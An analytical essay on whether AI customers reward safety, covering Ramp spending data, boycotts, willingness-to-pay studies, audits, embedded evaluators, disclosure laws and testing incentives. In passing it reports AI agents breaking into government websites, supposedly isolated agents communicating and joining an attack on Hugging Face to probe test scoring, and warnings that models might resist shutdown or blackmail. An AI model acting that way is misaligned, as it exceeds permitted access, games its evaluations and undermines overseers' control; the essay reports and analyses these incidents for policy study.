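Ramp, an expense-management company, publishes monthly figures on which AI suppliers its customers pay. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the figures cover more than 85,000 US businesses and count any payment during the month. They describe only Ramp's customers, not all US businesses. The figures below come from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026), *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* (Ramp) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Changes are in percentage points.

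| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in businesses paying any AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 39.8% (+0.09) | 43.8% (+0.34) | +0.40 |
| September | 40.6% (+1.12) | 43.8% (+0.25) | +0.62 |
| October | 40.6% (no change) | 44.8% (+1.1) | +1.0 |

In August, the first full month after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, OpenAI's share grew 0.31 percentage points less than overall AI adoption, a gap of about 260 businesses out of 85,000. That might be a small reaction to the attack, but the data are too rough to tell. Ramp's September figures imply that OpenAI's August share was about 39.5%, not the 39.8% first reported, so the revision was about as large as the gap.

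In September 2026, OpenAI published its six incident reports and disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. It also gained more customers than Anthropic that month, probably because it launched GPT-6 Astra. For a rough comparison, when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's share rose by 1.5 points and overall adoption by 1.2, according to Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025). OpenAI's growth exceeded overall growth by 0.3 points then and by 0.5 in September 2026. The incidents didn't visibly weaken the second launch, though the two models and their markets were different.

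Counting customers could also miss the reaction that would hurt a developer most. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. These are mostly technology and finance companies, which are probably among the buyers best able to judge a safety report. If a quarter of them left a developer that depended on them this much, it would lose 20% of its revenue, but its share of businesses would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point.

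These heavy users' spending per employee did fall by 9.7% in August. Ramp suggests summer holidays and falling prices as reasons. The average price per million tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) had dropped 41% since March, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. By October, the group's spending had reached a new peak.

Business customers respond to price. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have moved some work to Chinese models that cost 60% to 90% less than American ones.

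### Danger, politics and values

The clearest case of customers leaving an AI developer in 2026 followed a dispute about military use. In late February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after the Trump administration moved to blacklist Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without limits. Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI* cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% the next day. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37% on the day of the deal and 51% the day after.

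The number of people who left for good is much less certain. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the campaign group QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters. That figure includes people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, that would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

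Anthropic was already gaining business customers before the dispute. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) shows the share of businesses paying Anthropic rising from 16.7% to 19.5% in January, while OpenAI's share fell from 36.8% to 35.9%. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) gives 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI in April. Excluding April's changes, these figures imply that Anthropic gained about 11 points over February and March, while OpenAI lost less than one. Most of Anthropic's new customers in those two months therefore can't have been businesses that had stopped paying OpenAI.

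Some people may have removed ChatGPT because they worried about autonomous weapons harming others, rather than to protect themselves from a faulty product. If so, the boycott counts against the view that buyers pay only for their own safety. But QuitGPT's website also attacked Donald Trump and US immigration enforcement, and the download figures don't show whether people left because of weapons or because they disliked Trump. Leaving was also unusually easy because the story was simple and a well-known competitor had just taken the opposite position.

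By contrast, the Pentagon, a far larger customer than any of the boycotters, cancelled Anthropic's contract because of the company's restrictions. Mother Jones cites a report in the Intercept that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". When Hugging Face tried to use leading US models to analyse the attack on its own systems, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run itself.

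Straight Arrow News reports that South Korea temporarily removed the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from its app stores over allegations that it sent users' data to China without consent. The removal reflects a regulator's view of the risk, so it doesn't show whether users would have stopped using DeepSeek on their own. It is also consistent with American companies' decisions to use Chinese models, because a company can run a model on its own computers without sending data to the developer.

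In June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government website with health insurance statistics. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a taskforce and considered referring the case to the police, but mentions no decision to stop using OpenAI's products. The government was a victim of the break-in whether or not it was an OpenAI customer, so the police were more useful to it than a change of supplier.

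Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, had caused a scandal by generating sexual images of real people. In October, 6.3% of businesses using Ramp paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points from September, a larger gain than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Kharazian attributes the gain to SpaceXAI's coding tools and a popular agent. The images harmed the people shown in them but posed little risk to companies buying a coding tool. Some customers may have left at the time of the scandal, which the October figures wouldn't show.

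### What people say they would pay

Experiments can vary a product's safety while holding its price and quality fixed, which no news event does. The closest precedent is for internet-connected consumer products. *Security Update Labels* (2019) reports a conjoint experiment with more than 1,400 participants. In this kind of experiment, people choose between products that differ in several features at once, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. The guaranteed period of security updates accounted for between 8% and 35% of the choice, depending on how risky people thought the type of product was. For products they considered risky, it mattered about twice as much as other important features.

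A label about updates is easier to act on than one about an AI model's behaviour, because it gives a date. But the result suggests that shoppers will give up other features for safety if the label is clear and the danger seems real to them.

Some conjoint experiments on AI have surveyed the people it affects rather than its buyers. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants chose which of two hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed in, for instance, whether the AI or a human made the final decision. But employers buy these systems, so applicants' preferences affect a developer only if employers fear losing good candidates.

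*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, with odds ratios of 1.45 for a one-off payment and 1.52 for a monthly one. If half of a group would pay monthly, an odds ratio of 1.52 means that about 60% of a group one unit higher on the trust measure would. But among people willing to pay, trust had no significant association with the amount. These answers suggest that trust mainly brings in more buyers, whereas safety in the licence example raised the price each buyer would accept. Both effects are worth money to a developer. However, the study measured trust in AI generally, and people who trust AI may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect what they pay.

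In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a privacy label on an AI service that personalised its results. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, but participants who used the personalisation offered more than theory predicted for them. Buyers seem to have priced the risk about right, as the idealised market requires. However, the label guaranteed that no data would leak, and the paper acknowledges that many real labels couldn't send such a strong signal. A safety label on an advanced AI model couldn't either, because its developer can't truthfully guarantee that the model will never cause a catastrophe.

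*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot, some with no label and others under one of three banners. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed participants' opinion of the chatbot, but not its influence on them. The researchers recruited enough people to detect differences of at least 0.15 standard deviations, so on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, they could have missed a shift of less than about a quarter of a point. Participants couldn't switch to a less flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels would have led customers to leave.

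Stated preferences can show whether people understand a label and which features they would give up for it. They are weak evidence of how much people would pay, because participants don't have to spend any money. Participants are also shown the label and usually have no reason to doubt it, whereas someone choosing between chatbots has to find the information and decide whether to believe the company that published it.

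### Why attentive buyers may stay where they are

Market shares can stay the same even if every buyer reads the news and takes it seriously. Suppose two developers sell the contract-drafting licence for $20 each, and buyers expect $4 of harm from either. A buyer who values a harmless licence at $30 gains $6 from each. One developer then discloses an accident, and buyers raise their estimate of the harm from its licence to $7. That buyer now gains only $3 from it, so moving to the competitor is worthwhile only if switching costs less than $3.

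If the competitor discloses a similar accident a few days later, buyers gain $3 from either licence and no longer have a reason to switch. They still buy one, because a gain of $3 is better than nothing. The most they would pay has fallen from $26 to $23, but competition had already pushed the price below $23, so neither developer loses revenue.

OpenAI's customers were in a similar position. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI's admission. Few large companies could have chosen a new supplier in that time, and those that waited learned that Anthropic, the most obvious alternative, had a similar problem.

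The difficulty of switching seems to explain less. Ramp (2026) found in May that 52% of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Contracts rarely prevent customers from switching, according to Ramp, and discounts can give them another reason to try a competitor. Companies that have built software around one model still have to test a replacement, but many could move some of their work within a day. A business that pays both developers can move work between them without changing either one's share of customers in Ramp's figures.

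### What candour costs a developer

Now suppose the second developer has had a similar accident but keeps quiet. Buyers still expect $7 of harm from the open developer and $4 from the silent one, so the open developer has to cut its price by $3 to keep them. If buyers trust silence as much as many receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment did, the open developer loses money by disclosing an accident that its competitor has also had.

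OpenAI's dealings with Australia show how disclosure can add to a company's troubles. A company that never searched for misbehaviour by its models would have none to report, but OpenAI did search its records and, according to ITPro, found the break-in that way. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI's later apology revealed activity on other Australian systems, including a crime-mapping tool and a health reporting system. OpenAI then disclosed a fourth case, involving a wildfire database.

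Much of the anger, however, was about OpenAI's delay. The company found the break-in in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The prime minister complained about both the wait and the email. This part of the criticism was not a penalty for candour, because OpenAI might have avoided it by reporting sooner.

OpenAI's disclosures led to bad headlines and an official investigation, but no visible loss of business customers, since its share of Ramp's businesses rose that month. The disclosures may still have reduced sales if Astra would have attracted even more customers without them. The prospect of bad headlines may also discourage developers from searching for incidents, even if no customers leave, because a company may expect a week of hostile coverage for each one it publishes.

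### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could start with real-money bids. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI models and entered the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one model at random, and anyone who had bid at least its price got access at that price. Bids didn't affect the price, so participants did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a similar method for an AI tool. Participants could earn $0.50 by completing a task with the tool, so someone who thought they had an 80% chance of success should have bid $0.40.

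To measure how much buyers value safety, researchers could have participants bid on AI models with the names hidden, and show half of the participants an independently checked rate of harmful errors for each model. The difference between the two groups' bids would show how much they valued the safety information. Researchers could then reveal the developers' names to some participants to measure how much politics and reputation also affect the bids.

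Researchers can learn little about companies from bids for a week's subscription, so the main experiment would have to take place where companies buy AI. A platform that sells several developers' models could randomly divide its customers into three groups. One group would see comparable incident rates beside the prices, another would see recent news stories about the same incidents, and a control group would see neither. The researchers would track how much each customer spent on each model over several months, so that they also counted customers who moved only part of their work.

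Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 40.6% of customers pay a given developer, which was OpenAI's share in October. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 38,000 businesses in each group. Together, the two groups would include most of Ramp's 85,000 businesses. Detecting a two-point fall would require about 9,500 per group, and comparing each business with its own past spending would reduce the number further.

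If customers moved to safer models after seeing comparable rates but not after reading the news, their problem would be poor information, and better disclosure could make safety profitable. If they ignored both, even when they would bear the harm themselves, disclosure would do little to change what they buy. The researchers could also show some customers the risk to themselves and others the risk to strangers, to find out how much buyers will pay for other people's safety.

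## Whether audits and disclosure laws can inform buyers

A platform could run that experiment only if someone supplied incident rates that customers would believe and could compare. Outside auditors might do this, or laws might require developers to. A fair test of either remedy is whether it gives buyers credible information about expected harm that they can compare across developers. A credible report on one developer doesn't help a buyer choose between two, and a high score for documentation doesn't show how often a system causes harm.

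### What an auditor could vouch for

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, returned to the problem in January 2026 with 47 co-authors. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), they argue that developers have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that interpreting them takes an expert anyway. They propose that outside auditors examine this material in private and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with company accounts. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but not broad economic change. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are obvious candidates to do such audits.

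The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
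| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

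Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought that if investment started soon, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of a conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor, so buyers would be wrong to read the levels as safety ratings. An accurate audit can also mislead buyers if the developer sells some customers a version the auditor never saw, or relaxes a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want conclusions to lapse automatically when the system changes significantly.

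None of the sample audit conclusions gives a figure for expected harm. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the developer followed its own release procedure.

Audits may give buyers enough information to reward care. An auditor can supply the proof of care that buyers lack in Daughety and Reinganum's hidden-care result, and buyers then need only a rough idea of how much harm the extra care prevents.

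Suppose a fifth of the developers selling the contract-drafting licence take no care, leaving $12 of expected harm per licence, and the rest take medium care, leaving $4. Buyers who can't tell them apart expect $5.60 of harm. If careful developers always pass an audit and half of the careless ones fail, buyers expect $4.89 of harm from a developer that passes, so a pass is worth 71 cents a licence. If the audit instead catches 90% of careless developers, a pass is worth $1.40.

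A careful developer that sells a million licences would gain about $710,000 from the weaker audit and $1.4 million from the stronger one. Either audit could pay for itself at the estimated prices of AAL-1 and AAL-2. A developer that sells 100,000 licences would lose money on either audit, unless buyers began to treat the lack of one as a bad sign. The fee is trivial for the largest developers. OpenAI, for example, made about $1 million in sales every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

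### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how important access is. In August 2026, METR publicly reported that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

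Two people from METR and one from another non-profit did the assessment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Three people would each have to read about eight items a minute to get through 70,000 messages and files in six eight-hour days. The assessors gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

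Customers learned far more about the attack than they would have from a press release. But the investigators explained only one incident, so their findings don't show how often OpenAI's products cause damage or whether Anthropic's cause less.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access. Outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

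More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the new arrangement. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

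Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four evaluators:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice.
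- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward), including any that OpenAI's own monitors missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

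OpenAI gives outside evaluators less access than it promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who said no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

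Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. The evaluators did win the right to report limits on their access. Apollo can disclose how redactions affected its conclusions, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can discount a report according to what its writers could not examine.

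Buyers have to wait for the results, because Transluce's six weeks began in early December and Apollo's four months can't end before March 2027. The reports will be hard to compare because each evaluator is answering a different question on different terms. METR's work is the most likely to produce a comparison, since it has agreements with both companies. But Reuters reports that the developers discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets and make comparisons harder.

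The subjects audited are also not closely related to a customer's own risk. Apollo, for example, will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Whether they have tried matters a great deal to the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody outside the company can see it. But a law firm choosing contract software would learn little from the result about the chance of a $10,000 error.

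### When the audited company pays

An auditor would have no credibility if its fee depended on a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor paid a fixed fee may expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They recommend bans on auditors holding shares in their clients, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into ways of paying auditors that don't involve the audited company. At AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3), someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

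Other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are few frontier AI developers. A large firm like Accenture could easily meet the limit, though such firms may have other business with the same developers.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, and OpenAI could refuse. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

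A fund that all developers paid into could choose and pay the auditor. A developer could then no longer pressure the auditor by threatening to withhold a contract, but it would still control the auditor's access to its systems unless a law or purchasing agreement required it to cooperate.

### Grades for developers, and for restaurants

Few buyers will read an audit report, so a simple grade might reach more of them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. Its July 2025 index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

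A buyer who sees only the C+ doesn't learn about the D, and the grade doesn't measure harm. In a survey for the index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies which outsiders had tested their models before release. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and three independent laboratories, which had received both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. A company can earn credit for inviting testers, but a buyer would also want to know what the testers found.

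Coarse grades also distort the incentive to improve. Suppose that systems graded A have up to $5 of expected harm per licence, with an average of $3, while those graded B have $5 to $10, with an average of $7. Buyers pay $27 for an A and $23 for a B. A developer whose system has $5.20 of expected harm can raise its price by $4 by reducing the harm to $4.90, but gains nothing by reducing it further to $1.

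Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known test of whether this kind of disclosure works. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. For years this was a favourite example of disclosure making a product safer.

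Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and could not confirm the fall in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions were bound to drop afterwards. They dropped by a similar amount in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The study disputes only the effect on illness, so customers may still have chosen cleaner restaurants.

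Restaurant hygiene grades were about as easy to use as a disclosure can be. Public inspectors awarded them under one set of rules, and diners saw them at the door. Researchers still disagree about whether fewer people fell ill, even though they have hospital records to count. They would find it much harder to show that a grade for AI developers had prevented harm.

### One set of figures for several readers

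Tomei and colleagues argue that standardised disclosures would give insurers, auditors, purchasers and investors the facts they all lack about how dangerous a system is. Insurers could charge careless companies more, as some cyber insurers do with customers whose security is weak, and investors could hold back their money. Insurers' use of disclosures might then benefit even individuals who never read them.

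Suppose developers had to report serious incidents per million agent tasks, with one definition of "serious" and an auditor checking the totals. If a system had five incidents per million tasks and each cost $50,000, a company running 10,000 tasks a year would expect to lose $2,500 a year. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect $2.5 million in annual claims. It would also need to know how many customers could have incidents on the same day, which a single average doesn't show. An investor could use the incident rate to estimate future lawsuits.

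If each company used its own definition, the rates would be no easier to compare than OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales figures. Tomei and colleagues also recognise that full disclosure could expose proprietary technology, and they see audits as a compromise between secrecy and publishing everything.

### What disclosure laws require

Existing rules were written to inform governments and the public, and they mostly cover catastrophes. The table lists the main reporting duties they place on the largest developers.

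| Measure | What developers report | To whom | By when | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | The public | Framework changes within 30 days, model report by release | Both, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
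| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and safety incidents | The public for the framework, a state financial services office for incidents | 72 hours for incidents | The framework, with redactions, and the office's yearly reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office | Model report by release | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce major risks |
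| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No general duty to publish |
| White House accord | Nothing by law; companies agree to outside assessment of their safety controls | An auditor or evaluator they choose | No legal deadline | Whatever companies and evaluators publish |

Audit and disclosure rules are least useful to buyers for learning about incidents, which would be their best evidence of expected harm. Incident reports mostly go to officials, and California's summaries will not name the developer, so buyers can't use those summaries to compare companies.

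California's definitions also exclude most losses a customer might suffer. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if one event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A coding agent that wiped out a customer's $5 million database would fall far below that threshold. The law's incident categories mostly require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so even an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not fit any of them. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and harms like emotional dependence not at all. They find that the EU code covers the first three fully and the last partly.

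One provision of the EU Act directly helps buyers that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. The model's developer must give these companies documentation of what the model can do and where it is limited. A software firm choosing a model therefore has a legal claim to information that its own customers lack.

SB 53 makes published statements somewhat more credible because it forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI makes in sales every 13 minutes. A lawsuit may cost much more and reveal more. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had published six incident reports in September. No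 court has tested the state's figure yet, but if it is roughly right, customers learned the scale of the problem from the lawsuit rather than from OpenAI's disclosures.

The White House accord has the weakest terms of the measures, but it has had some effect. OpenAI cited it as a reason for inviting its four evaluators, and Anthropic cited it alongside its own earlier pledge.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

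Securities law requires more of a company than any of these AI laws, but for the benefit of shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus has been public since October, and the company has since raised $81 billion in its share sale, according to Hindustan Times. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June, which lets it keep its draft from the public until shortly before it sells shares. OpenAI hopes to list in 2027.

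*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News reports that Anthropic also warns that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. NDTV Profit reports that the company concedes that its safeguards may be out of date or accidentally switched off, and that how carefully it verifies customers depends on how they buy access.

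Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so they have good reason to believe that Anthropic hasn't invented the dangers described in its own. But the risk of a lawsuit also encourages a company to list every danger it can think of. A warning that a model could cause a catastrophe doesn't include a probability, and any frontier developer could truthfully give the same warning. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus.

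Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers how AI might harm shareholders but not how it might harm everyone else. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention the loss of human skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would explain, for instance, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the authority to overrule it. His own register of AI risks has 103 entries and records who bore the harm. Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that its disclosures describe efforts more than results.

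Shareholders share customers' interest in a harm only when it is large enough to affect the company. A $50 million loss to customers would equal about 0.3% of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. Still, investors sometimes get information that the system card lacks, as they did about Anthropic's AI research threshold.

### How a duty to disclose can backfire

Details published under mandatory disclosure can help attackers, which is a reason to withhold methods but not incident rates. California lets developers redact sensitive details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

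Developers may also write disclosures to limit their legal risk rather than to inform buyers. Anthropic's risk factors take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. A ban on false statements can make disclosures even less informative, because a developer may have to defend "a 0.4% chance" in court but is fairly safe publishing "low". To get figures, a law has to require them and protect developers whose honest estimates turn out to be wrong.

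One objection to disclosure laws is that developers forced to publish test results may stop testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) developed this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Suppose the contract-drafting licence carries either $4 or $12 of expected harm, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. A test costing 50 cents a licence would reveal the correct figure. Buyers pay $30 minus the harm they expect, and can't see whether the developer has run the test. The table gives the developer's average revenue per licence, minus the cost of any test.

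| Rule, and what buyers make of silence | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must publish any result, so silence means it didn't test | 21.50 | 22 |
| Developer may stay silent, and buyers assume it didn't test | 23.50 | 22 |
| Developer may stay silent, and buyers assume a bad result | 21.50 | 18 |

If the developer must publish any test result, a good one raises the price to $26 and a bad one lowers it to $18. The average is still $22, so the test only adds a cost and the developer skips it. Buyers believe that the developer doesn't know how the test would turn out, because it would have had to publish a result.

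Without a duty to disclose test results, a developer that buyers think hasn't tested can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so it profits from testing. Buyers realize this and start to treat silence as a bad result. The developer then has to test, because it gets only $18 without a good result to show. Buyers therefore end up fully informed when disclosure is voluntary, though they would learn nothing if it were compulsory.

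The argument depends on buyers being suspicious when the developer discloses no result. If they behaved like many of the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment, they would keep paying $22 anyway, and the developer would keep testing and hiding its bad results. The argument also depends on the test being useful only for setting the price. In the example, every buyer buys the licence whatever the result, so skipping the test saves 50 cents and harms nobody. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) shows that sellers who can hide bad news may spend too much on acquiring information.

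The test becomes valuable if the developer can act on the result. Suppose a $3 repair would cut the harm from $12 to $4. A developer that tests, repairs if necessary and publishes the outcome earns an average of $24 after the cost of the test and repair, compared with $22 if it doesn't test, so it will test even if it must disclose the result. A duty to disclose therefore discourages testing most when the developer can't profitably fix the danger. Such dangers include those to people other than its customers, because customers won't pay for the repair and publication may bring lawsuits.

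The usual reply is to require developers to test as well. A developer then pays for the tests whatever it expects to find, and can't claim ignorance. But somebody has to decide which tests count. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments that their own frameworks call for, so a developer whose framework calls for less assessment has less to publish. The EU code goes further by requiring evaluations of major risks, in many cases with independent outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose the methods and set the criteria for success in advance.

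The equivalent for incidents is a duty to search, and an auditor could measure how well a developer had searched. In the earlier example, one developer has 40 incidents and reports 36, and another has 100 and reports 20. An auditor independently searches both developers' records and finds half of the incidents at each. At the first developer, 18 of the 20 incidents the auditor finds are on the company's list, which suggests that the company catches about 90% of its incidents and has had about 40. At the second, 10 of the 50 incidents the auditor finds are on the list, which suggests that the company catches 20% and has had about 100.

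If a developer and an auditor search the same runs separately for incidents, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the total, including incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate could be too low if some incidents are hard for both searchers to recognise, especially if the auditor relies on the same AI tools as the developer. But it would keep a developer from looking more dangerous just because it searched harder, and buyers could compare two developers by dividing each one's estimated total by its number of runs.
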